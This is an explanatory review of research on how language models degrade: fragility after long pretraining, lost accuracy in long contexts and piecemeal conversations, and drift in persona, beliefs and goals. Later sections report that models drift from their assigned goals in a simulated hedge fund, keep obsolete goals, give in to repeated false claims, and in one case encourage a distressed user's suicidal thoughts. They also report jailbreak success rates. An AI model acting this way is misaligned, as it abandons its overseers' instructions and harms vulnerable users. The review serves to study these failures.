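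In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) examined open models with up to 32 billion weights, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. They argue that Kumar and colleagues mistook an effect of the learning rate for an effect of the amount of training text. In SmolLM3, the error from rounding the weights rose early, stayed fairly level through about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, and rose sharply only when the learning rate fell.

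Their controlled runs support this reading. They trained a 160-million-weight model for different lengths of time, up to 100 billion tokens, holding the learning rate constant and then lowering it at the end. The rounding error was about the same for every length. When they repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment with this schedule, a 70-million-weight model's rounding error still grew with the amount of training text, but more slowly than under the original schedule.

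So the schedule probably accounts for much of the fragility, though the amount of text also has its own effect, at least in very small models. A general warning that more pretraining data makes models harder to quantize is therefore hard to defend. None of these studies has made an equally clean comparison for fine-tuning at large scale.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Overtraining overlaps with two older problems. One is forgetting, which happens when new training changes weights that an old skill depends on. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) gives a small example, following 43 terms from a biological catalogue whose identifier codes a model already knew. Fine-tuning on other terms made the model lose some of these codes, and the risk of losing a code was 90% lower for terms that the fine-tuning data included. Any model can forget, and longer pretraining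 can make forgetting worse, but this counts as overtraining only if the extra forgetting exceeds what the extra pretraining gained.

Loss of plasticity means that a network gradually becomes unable to learn. Dohare and colleagues reported on it in *Nature* in 2024, and most earlier work concerned small networks or reinforcement learning. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests for it in small language models by training them on eight languages in a repeating cycle and measuring how well they then learn Vietnamese. A model has begun to lose plasticity when its loss during the Vietnamese test starts to trend upward from one training language to the next.

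A model can forget a great deal and still learn quickly. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more plastic because they pick up new features easily and lose old ones just as easily. But forgetting alone doesn't easily explain the OLMo-1B result, since the model with more pretraining also got worse at following instructions, the skill fine-tuning was supposed to teach. Experiments have to measure the new task and the old abilities separately to distinguish forgetting from trouble learning.

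### Larger models and possible remedies

The 7-billion-weight result does not prove that larger models are safe. OLMo-1B began to show overtraining at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per weight. After 3 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-weight model has been trained on only about 430 tokens per weight. If that ratio is what matters, as Kumar and colleagues' formula suggests for rounding, the larger model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same point. That is not far beyond the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3 8B. But Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that the ratio alone determines when overtraining begins.

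Later work confirms parts of the claim. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) again finds that ordinary fine-tuning gives worse results as pretraining gets longer. Rofin and colleagues found that forgetting increased in models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Yano and colleagues extended the evidence on learning rates to models with 8 billion weights, but they compared schedules, not amounts of text. The original claim, that more text alone makes the fine-tuned model worse, is therefore well supported in small models but unsettled in large ones.

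Changing the pretraining method can also reduce the fragility. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which at each step shifts the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the loss, computes the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training toward weights that tolerate small changes. They pretrained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code until they had learned it equally well. Loss on text like the pretraining data rose by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after pretraining with sharpness-aware minimisation.

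The method roughly doubles the computation needed for each step, so the researchers' larger test applied it only to a final 50 billion tokens of training, on an OLMo model with 1 billion weights that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, this model scored slightly lower than one trained without the method (42.9 against 43.2). It then lost 31% less of its general ability when fine-tuned on mathematics, and 40% less when stored in 4 bits. The paper's conclusion reports no such gain for fine-tuning on a music dataset. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on the original overtraining study, so a test by another group would be useful.

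Developers who can't change the pretraining can make the switch to fine-tuning less abrupt. *Loss Smoothing* tests moving gradually from the pretraining objective to the fine-tuning one, and compares this with mixing a fixed share of pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Both methods reduced the decline from long pretraining while keeping strong performance on the new task. These experiments concern fine-tuning on examples, and Watts and colleagues leave open whether the same fragility matters in reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of how developers finish training their models.

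## Loss of accuracy in long inputs and conversations

A model can become less accurate as its context fills up, even if its weights don't change. It may have to search more text for the fact it needs. The extra text may also lower its accuracy even after it has found that fact. Or the user may explain the task a piece at a time, so that the model answers before it has all the information. People who complain that chatbots get worse in long chats usually don't distinguish between these causes, although the last one can occur in a conversation of only two messages.

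### More text to search

The standard test of how well a model searches its context is to hide one sentence, the needle, in a long document and ask a question that the sentence answers. By 2025 the leading models scored almost perfectly, but the question usually shared words with the needle, which makes the needle easy to find. In *Context Rot* (July 2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on harder versions of the test. They work at Chroma, which sells search software for AI systems and gains if developers distrust long contexts, but they published their code for others to check.

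To isolate the effect of length, the researchers kept the question and the needle (the passage containing the answer) the same and changed only the amount of irrelevant text around it. They tested eight lengths and 11 needle positions. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. Each question had eight needles, some worded closely to the question and some more loosely. In short documents, the better models found even the loosely worded needles, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain why accuracy fell as the documents grew. Accuracy fell faster for the loosely worded needles. The needle's position made no notable difference, so this effect is separate from the bias against the middle of the context.

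A simplified picture of attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on earlier text, suggests why length and loose wording make each other worse. The model gives every earlier token a relevance score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the needle scores m higher than each of n irrelevant tokens, its weight is

e^m / (e^m + n).

With m = 10, the needle gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 18% among 100,000. With a weaker match, m = 8, these shares fall to 75% and 3%. The numbers are only an illustration, because real models run many such calculations in parallel and in sequence, and can learn to separate the scores more sharply.

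Text that resembles the answer lowers accuracy more than text on another subject. Hong and colleagues added such sentences to the input, including one about writing advice from a college professor. One sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with input length. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer, which a user is less likely to notice.

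### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do worse in long contexts even when they have found the right text. They took short problems and inserted filler between the facts at the start and the question at the end. The problems came from school mathematics, multiple-choice exams and programming, plus a simple exercise in adding three numbers from a list of 50. In a separate check, the model had to recite the facts and the question word for word.

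When filler lengthened the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. In another example, a model was given x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and it correctly gave x3 as 146. With 25,000 spaces inserted before the question, it copied out all three facts, noted that x2 was 100, and then concluded that it did not have the value of x2.

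Du and colleagues first used essays as filler, then blank spaces, and finally masked the filler so that the model's attention could not reach it at all. In the masked version only the distance between the facts and the question differed from the short problem. Accuracy (in %) still fell:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | With 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | With 30,000 masked tokens |
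|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice exams | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Du and colleagues point to training as a likely cause of these losses. A model that has rarely had to connect facts across 30,000 tokens may do it badly, even when the tokens in between are masked. Competition for attention can't be the cause, because masked tokens get no weight.

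The researchers also moved the facts next to the question, with the spaces before both, and accuracy still fell by up to 20%. Distance between the facts and the question can't explain that drop, but the spaces were visible to the model in this experiment, and thousands of consecutive spaces are an unusual input that might itself lower accuracy. Each experiment therefore leaves one other explanation open, and the paper's title is slightly stronger than either result supports. The finding still matters in practice because real contexts have both distance and competing text.

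The large commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall on the additions, but it fell by 7 points in mathematics and 1 point on the exams. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points in mathematics. A Claude model's exam score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model was probably refusing or failing to choose an option rather than reasoning badly. The paper prints identical figures for that model on two tasks, so at least one set must be wrong. It did not check the commercial models' recitation, because they sometimes refused to recite long inputs.

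As a remedy, Du and colleagues propose having the model copy out the relevant facts, then giving it only those facts and the question in a fresh context. On mathematics problems accompanied by about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. It raised GPT-4o's score by at most 4 points on a benchmark of questions about long documents. The method depends on the model finding everything it needs in the first step.

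These measurements are a poor guide to how large the effect is in models of late 2026. The largest losses come from two small models from 2024, and Queen and Zou's retest found that models no longer had trouble with facts in the middle of a long context. But that retest was about finding facts, and Du and colleagues found that a model can find the facts it needs and still answer incorrectly.

### A habit that overrides the instruction

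Length can also matter when an instruction goes against something the model has learned to do. Psychologists use the Stroop task to study this in people. Someone sees the word RED printed in blue and has to name the ink colour, suppressing the habit of reading the word. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave the task to language models as images of word lists. PNAS Nexus published the finished study in June 2026.

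The Stroop test asks for the colour each word is printed in, even when the word names a different colour. GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with five mismatched words, 57% with ten and 15% with 40, according to Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words and fell to 24% at 40. When a list mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones dropped to nearly zero. Patel and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

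Accuracy falls too steeply for compounding errors to explain it. Even if 91% were the chance of getting a whole five-word list right, a constant accuracy per word would give 83% for ten words and 47% for 40. When the models were wrong, they mostly gave the word itself instead of its colour. They had not simply lost their place or misread the colours, because they were almost perfect at naming the colour of strings of X's.

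The published results compare short lists with long ones. SciTechDaily and other outlets described models that lose track of their goal as the test continues, but the results don't establish that a model starts a 40-word list well and lapses halfway through. The length of the list may instead cause it to read the words from the beginning.

Patel and colleagues conclude that these models lack a mechanism for enforcing a goal over a stronger habit, and that this is a fundamental limit of their design. Patel was more cautious in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*. He said that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, and that models which write and run code tend to solve the task perfectly. He regards using code as avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision to stop reading. That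 objection is fair if the aim is to study attention, but code is adequate for someone who just needs the colours named.

*CogBattery* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the limit is fundamental. In its text version of the task, which used single words instead of lists, models scored 93% when word and colour matched and 56% when they didn't, while people scored 98% and 93%. But the effect was much smaller in models with at least 27 billion weights. If size reduces interference on single words, larger models may also handle longer lists before their accuracy collapses.

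Storing information and controlling what to do with it seem to be separate abilities. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park et al., 2026) tested six open models, the newest from 2024. All could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while a person typically manages seven. On a card-sorting test, in which the rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 turns and the player has to infer it from feedback, all of them scored well below the usual human accuracy of 70–80%. More turns under the same rule did not help the models the way they help people. Two reasoning models did better on a single-turn test of attention but not on the card sorting. Lower numerical precision may explain some of the shortfall, since the larger models ran at 4 bits per weight.

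### Instructions revealed one message at a time

In all these tests the model has the whole task from the start, but people often begin with a vague request and add details later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this lowers accuracy. They split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces that together carried the same information. In one of the original problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. The split version opens by asking how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

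A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It chose which piece to reveal next, put it into conversational words, and revealed at most one per turn. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models on each instruction ten times in each of three settings, for over 200,000 simulated conversations in total. In the control setting, the model got all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, had these average scores out of 100:

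| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% of their original value when the pieces came one at a time. With the bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so lost information or clumsy wording accounts for little of the fall. Scores fell even though the conversations gave models an advantage on tasks with a right answer, where a model could try at every turn and needed to succeed only once.

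In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and Hayashi split the same 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Most of the drop in performance appeared with two pieces, and adding more did not make it much worse. Performance depended mainly on whether the models got the whole task at once or in more than one message, rather than declining gradually as the word "degradation" suggests.

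### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and Hayashi divide the fall into two parts, using the ten scores that a model gets on the same instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of those scores, which is roughly how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The invented scores below are for 11 runs instead of ten, so that the two percentiles are the second-highest and second-lowest scores.

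| Setting | Scores, from lowest to highest | Mean | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 55, 60, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 95 | 79 | 90 | 30 |
| In pieces | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 85, 90 | 53 | 85 | 60 |

The best runs are almost as good as before, so aptitude falls by only 5 points. The worst runs are far worse, which doubles the unreliability and lowers the mean by 26 points. The real results followed the same pattern. On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task.

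The measures exaggerate the contrast between aptitude and unreliability, however. Four of the six tasks are marked right or wrong, so each run scores either 100 or 0. A model that used to succeed in all ten runs and now succeeds in five still has an aptitude of 100, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Aptitude on such a task falls only when nearly every run fails. The figures do show that the models can usually still do the task and that the extra error is mostly variance, but a 16% fall in aptitude does not show that the models keep most of their skill in a typical conversation.

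Turning off a model's randomness does little to make it more reliable when instructions arrive in pieces. A setting called temperature controls how freely a model picks words other than the most probable one, and at zero it should always pick the most probable. Lowering the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 for complete instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 for instructions in pieces. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability with instructions in pieces did not fall at all. Even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero, unreliability stayed at around 30. In practice, models at zero temperature are not fully repeatable, and a tiny difference in an early message can lead to a different assumption, which changes the rest of the conversation.

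### Early answers

The snowball problem shows how a conversation can go wrong. After the first message, a model may assume that Jay needs 100 snowballs and can make 30 an hour, and give an answer, which stays in the context. When the user later gives the real numbers, the model has to discard its own assumptions and keep the user's facts, although both are just earlier text. If it has worked out an answer of three hours (60 snowballs at 20 an hour), it has to redo the calculation when the user mentions melting. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so the right answer is five hours.

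Laban and Hayashi found that models often proposed complete solutions too early and then relied on them too heavily. The models tended to patch their previous attempts instead of starting again, so their answers became longer and more "bloated" as the conversation went on. Long answers also contained more assumptions, so more could go wrong in later turns. The models relied more on the first and last messages than on those between, a conversational form of position bias. Extra reasoning did not prevent these problems. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much accuracy as the other models, and reasoning models' responses were 33% longer on average.

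Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object to calling the models unreliable. They attribute the loss to a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets it, rather than to a lack of capability, and report that a method aimed at this gap reduces the loss considerably. Both accounts hold that the models could do the tasks, but they differ on the remedy. A vague opening message doesn't make clear whether the user wants a best guess now or has more to add, and a model that asked which was the case would avoid many of the early answers.

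### The retest and the remedy

Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy. In a retest reported in February 2026, Laban and his team found an average loss of 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10–20%, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had lost only 16% in the original study.

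The improvement from 39% to 33% may be smaller than it looks, because the two studies may have used different baselines. The 39% loss is relative to the original instruction, whereas The Decoder describes the 33% loss as relative to all the pieces in one message. Against that second baseline, the original loss is about 36%, so the improvement would be closer to 3 percentage points than 6. The headline also attributes the loss to chatting "too long", which the two-piece experiment contradicts.

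Repeating the user's information within the same conversation recovers part of the loss. Laban and Hayashi tried this on four of the tasks, with these average scores:

| Setting | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Each message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| A final message repeats all the pieces | 66.5 | 76.6 |

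In the last row, the final message contains everything the model needs, as in the first row, but GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. The only difference is the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own failed attempts.

This is a good reason to start a new chat. The researchers recommend asking the model to summarise all the requests so far and opening the new chat with that summary. The first row suggests how well this could work with a perfect summary, but a model that has mistaken its own assumption for a requirement may include it in the summary, where it will look like an instruction from the user. It is safer to ask the model to list only what the user requested, without its attempted answers, and to check the list before pasting it.

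### Simulated and real users

Laban and Hayashi think their simulation understates the loss of accuracy in real conversations, because their simulated user never wanders off the subject and has always supplied enough information to solve the task by the end. Laban also suspects that accuracy would fall more steeply with people who change their minds partway through. That is plausible, because a model would then have to discard things the user actually said as well as its own guesses.

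But the simulated user was also less helpful than real people often are. It revealed one piece of information at a time, even when a person would have given three, and it wasn't designed to point out mistakes. A real user who sees a program built on the wrong assumption can say so at once, although a model may also give up a correct answer when a user pushes back. Manual checks found errors by the simulator or the automatic marking in fewer than 5% of the inspected conversations, and these errors hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%, so they don't explain the result.

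The 39% loss was measured in simulated conversations that reveal one task bit by bit, so it also doesn't estimate the loss across all chatbot use. Many requests are complete from the start, and many long chats are a series of separate questions, for which Laban and Hayashi expect smaller losses. When real users do reveal one task bit by bit, the loss could be larger or smaller than in the simulation, depending mainly on how quickly they notice and correct a wrong assumption. An experiment could measure this directly by giving real users the same tasks and having half of them write out the full request first.

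## Drift in character, beliefs and goals

Evidence that a model's character, beliefs or goals drift during a run is more mixed than evidence that it loses accuracy. Newer models resist some of the pressures that changed older ones, and part of the reported drift comes from how researchers measured it.

### Why recent text can outweigh instructions

Developers usually set a chatbot's character in a system prompt, a block of instructions at the start of the context. The prompt stays the same length as the conversation grows, so a 200-token prompt falls from 20% of a 1,000-token context to 0.2% of a 100,000-token one. Most of the rest is conversation, including the model's own replies.

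Pretraining also teaches a model to continue a text the way it has been going. If a character in a novel has talked casually for ten pages, his next line will probably be casual too, even if the first page described him as formal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system prompt with an instruction to be formal makes a formal reply 100 times as likely as a casual one, and that each casual reply already in the context halves those odds. After seven casual replies, the odds are 100/2^7, or 0.78 to 1, so the next reply is more likely to be casual than formal. Each further casual reply lowers the odds again. The same process can also keep a model stable, because the model imitates its earlier formal replies too.

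Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of drift from instructions in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk for eight rounds under different system prompts. For example, one copy might have to reply in French while the other had to be joyful. Afterwards, they went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and used a short program to score how well the answer followed the instruction. The test questions never entered the conversation, so they could not affect later rounds.

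In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own instruction less and less. It also gradually began to follow its partner's instruction, which was not in its context. It could only have picked this up from the partner's messages, so imitation of recent text explains at least that part of the change.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model's lapses in following its system prompt came from declining attention to it. They tracked the prompt's share of attention in one small part of Llama 2 7B. The share stayed almost level within a reply and dropped sharply between turns, whereas evenly spread attention would have made it shrink with every new word. Boosting attention to the prompt gave a better balance between following the prompt and general performance than repeating the prompt before each message. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since more attention to an instruction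 might help the model follow it whatever had caused the lapse.

Context length alone may have little effect on a model's character. *Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) tested an agent with a detailed written identity and found no measurable change in its character up to 150,000 tokens when the context was filled with varied text. The character had seemed to fade in an initial test, but that test filled the context with the same bureaucratic text over and over. This is one author's study of one agent, but it suggests that the context's content matters more than its length.

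### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a study with Anthropic researchers, looked for drift inside the model. For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. They averaged the activations for each role, did the same for the model's ordinary answers, and defined the assistant axis as

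average for the ordinary assistant − average for all the other roles.

A new reply's position along this direction is a single number that measures how assistant-like the model's internal state is. In all three models, the researchers also found a similar direction without relying on this definition, by looking for the one along which the roles differed most from one another. Consultants and reviewers were near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were toward the other.

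Moving the activations along the axis also changed behaviour. When the researchers moved Qwen's activations away from the assistant end and told it to act as an economist, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. Larger shifts in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, to see which conversations move a model by themselves. Help with coding and writing kept the models close to the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. The models moved most after messages that revealed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded accounts of its experiences, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

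It is less clear whether this change is cumulative. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message, not on where the model was before. A model that has moved away during an emotional conversation might therefore move back when the user asks for a spreadsheet formula. But people rarely change the subject so abruptly, and one emotional exchange tends to lead to another.

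Distance from the assistant end is also only a partial predictor of harmful answers. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The model's position after the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers, so it explained about 15–27% of the variation. The role itself also mattered, since angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models close to the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

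Lu and colleagues then limited the movement with a method they call activation capping. At several layers of the network, they replaced the activations h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the assistant axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the current position on it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula adds 2v and moves it to 5. If the model is at 7, nothing changes. They set τ near the typical position of the ordinary assistant.

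Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But this reduction was measured on jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model break its rules, which imposed a harmful persona from the start. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models. A 60% reduction from those rates would still leave 26–35% of attempts succeeding.

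The evidence on conversations that go wrong by themselves consists of individual cases. In one, Llama gradually moved away from the assistant end while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping mitigated this, but it requires access to a model's activations, so users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it themselves.

### Long coding sessions

Lu and colleagues' coding conversations were short. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real programming sessions with the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, in which an agent can take thousands of steps over several hours. They copied the conversation at chosen points and asked the model 25 questions about identity in the copy, leaving the original undisturbed. A model that says in a fresh chat that it has no preferences might say after a long session that it prefers Python.

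This kind of drift appeared early and in models from several providers. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that coding keeps models close to the assistant end, because a model can become more frank about programming languages while still acting as an assistant. The comparison of 23 models used only one of the sessions, so it is a weak basis for ranking them.

When the agents continued the same task, the accumulated context made their tool calls more accurate, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the information it contained rather than to the drift. In ordinary chat without tools, the same context led to longer answers that broke formatting rules. Compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, neither reliably removed the drift nor made it worse. A single reminder of the original persona was enough to restore it, but control messages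 suggest that the reminder may have worked mainly by resetting the tone, regardless of what it said about the persona.

### Questionnaires and observed behaviour

Many studies of persona drift give the model a psychological questionnaire, but its answers can differ greatly from its behaviour. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) had models play students with different levels of ADHD symptoms. It compared each model's answers about itself with ratings of how it behaved in the conversation, both on a scale from 0 to 36:

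| Symptoms the model was told to show | Self-reported score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30.2 | 21.1 |
| Moderate | 18.0 | 16.6 |
| Low | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| No instruction | 18.2 | 4.4 |

When models were not told to play a persona, they reported about as many symptoms as when they played a moderate case, but they showed few in their behaviour. *Stable Personas* (2026) found a similar gap, with an average of 14.7 for self-reports and 2.2 for behaviour. Because the size of the gap depends on the persona, no fixed correction can turn a questionnaire score into a measure of behaviour. If the score changes by five points during a run, behaviour might have changed a lot or not at all.

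The questionnaires are also noisy. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* tested 25 open models with more than 2 million responses and found that changing the order of the questions could shift the scores considerably. Even models with over 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale, and including earlier conversation could make the scores more variable. Showing drift therefore requires comparing the change over a run with the variation between repeated measurements at the same point in the run.

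Some shifts are too consistent to be noise. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and found that their self-reported symptom scores were very stable between runs. But during nine exchanges of neutral dialogue, the scores rose in four of five models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and fell slightly in the fifth. The rise came mostly from questions about restricting food. These are questionnaire scores, so they don't establish that the simulated patients also behaved differently.

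Choosing a baseline for measuring drift is also difficult. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares the model's later behaviour with its behaviour at the first checkpoint, and notes that this measures stability rather than faithfulness to the instructions. A model that played its character wrongly from the start and never changed would get a perfect score.

Current models can do well on scores that measure faithfulness to a written character. *ANIMASK* (2026) put models from six families into simulated stories and interviewed them in character. With a persona description, their average scores for matching the character's traits ended within five points of where they began, on a 100-point scale. When the researchers removed the description for GPT, its score fell by 13 points over the story. This suggests that keeping a written persona in the context can help a model stay in character,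 at least in interviews.

### Beliefs under repeated false claims

The calculation for casual replies also applies to facts. Suppose training leaves a model with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a well-known fact and 3 to 1 in favour of an obscure one. If each repetition of the opposite claim divides the odds by 1.5, five repetitions reduce them to about 130 to 1 for the well-known fact and 0.4 to 1 for the obscure one, so the model now favours the false claim about the obscure fact. A careful reasoner would give little weight to repetition by the same person, but a model trained to continue text may give it more. Training on user ratings, as was done with GPT-4o, is another reason for a model to agree.

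In a University of Arizona study, all seven models tested were more susceptible to repeated misinformation on obscure subjects, according to University of Arizona News' *Study*. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm false claims during a conversation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely.

The study also tested how models responded to increasingly argumentative prompts. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the easiest to persuade, mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably, so the ranking is weak evidence that its beliefs changed.

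Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. This is a serious fault in a medical adviser, but it is closer to variance than to drift because the answers do not move steadily in one direction. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, corrected their errors every time the researchers gave them a second chance, so the conversation had evidently changed their answers without removing the correct information.

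Marvin Slepian, the senior author, says the same faults persisted throughout the three-year study. But developers have since replaced all seven models (the newest, DeepSeek-R1, is from January 2025), so the study can't show how easily a model from late 2026 gives in.

### Goals and inherited mistakes

An agent's goal is easier to check than a chatbot's beliefs because the agent acts on it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated hedge fund that Arike and colleagues created in 2025. In the 2025 study, several agents drifted from their assigned goal under pressure, and the main cause appeared to be that they continued patterns in their context.

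In the main test of the newer study, the system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while emails and news urged it to protect the environment. Stocks served one aim or the other, never both. Menon and colleagues measured drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget.

If the agent invests everything, the score is the share in the wrong stocks. An agent with 70% in profitable stocks and 30% in green ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3.

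Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models showed little or no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over partway through a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and continue it for ten steps. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal.

| Model | After taking over a drifted run | After a change of goal |
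|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Continued the drift | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Usually switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | Showed some drift | Kept the old goal |
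| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |

A model that never starts to drift can still continue another model's drift. This matters when agents hand work to one another, or when a developer switches to a newer model mid-task. When the goal changed, the history had the opposite effect, and Claude (without reasoning) and Qwen kept following an instruction that no longer applied.

Some of the measured drift may come from the inherited portfolio rather than the conversation. A model that takes over inherits both, so it starts with money in the wrong stocks and has to sell them. In a related test, models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old holdings. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to use its entire budget. But when they compared that prompt with one that didn't mention existing holdings, GPT-5-mini pursued its goal consistently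 only when the prompt mentioned them. A run with the same portfolio but a clean conversation history would show how much of the drift comes from the history.

A model's general obedience to system prompts didn't predict its resistance to drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the most prone to drift. Gemini usually followed the user in these conflicts, but it readily adopted a new goal when the system prompt changed.

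The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. When the newer models took over a run that had already drifted, all except Qwen largely recovered, perhaps partly because the choices were simpler. A model's trained values could also affect the result in either direction, since an agent that puts the sickest patients first may be acting on those values rather than losing track of its instructions.

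### When two models talk to each other

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they tended to move from philosophical discussion of consciousness to expressions of gratitude and spiritual themes, and sometimes ended in emojis or near silence. Two copies of one model share the same preferences and have only each other's text to work with, without a human user to keep bringing in new material.

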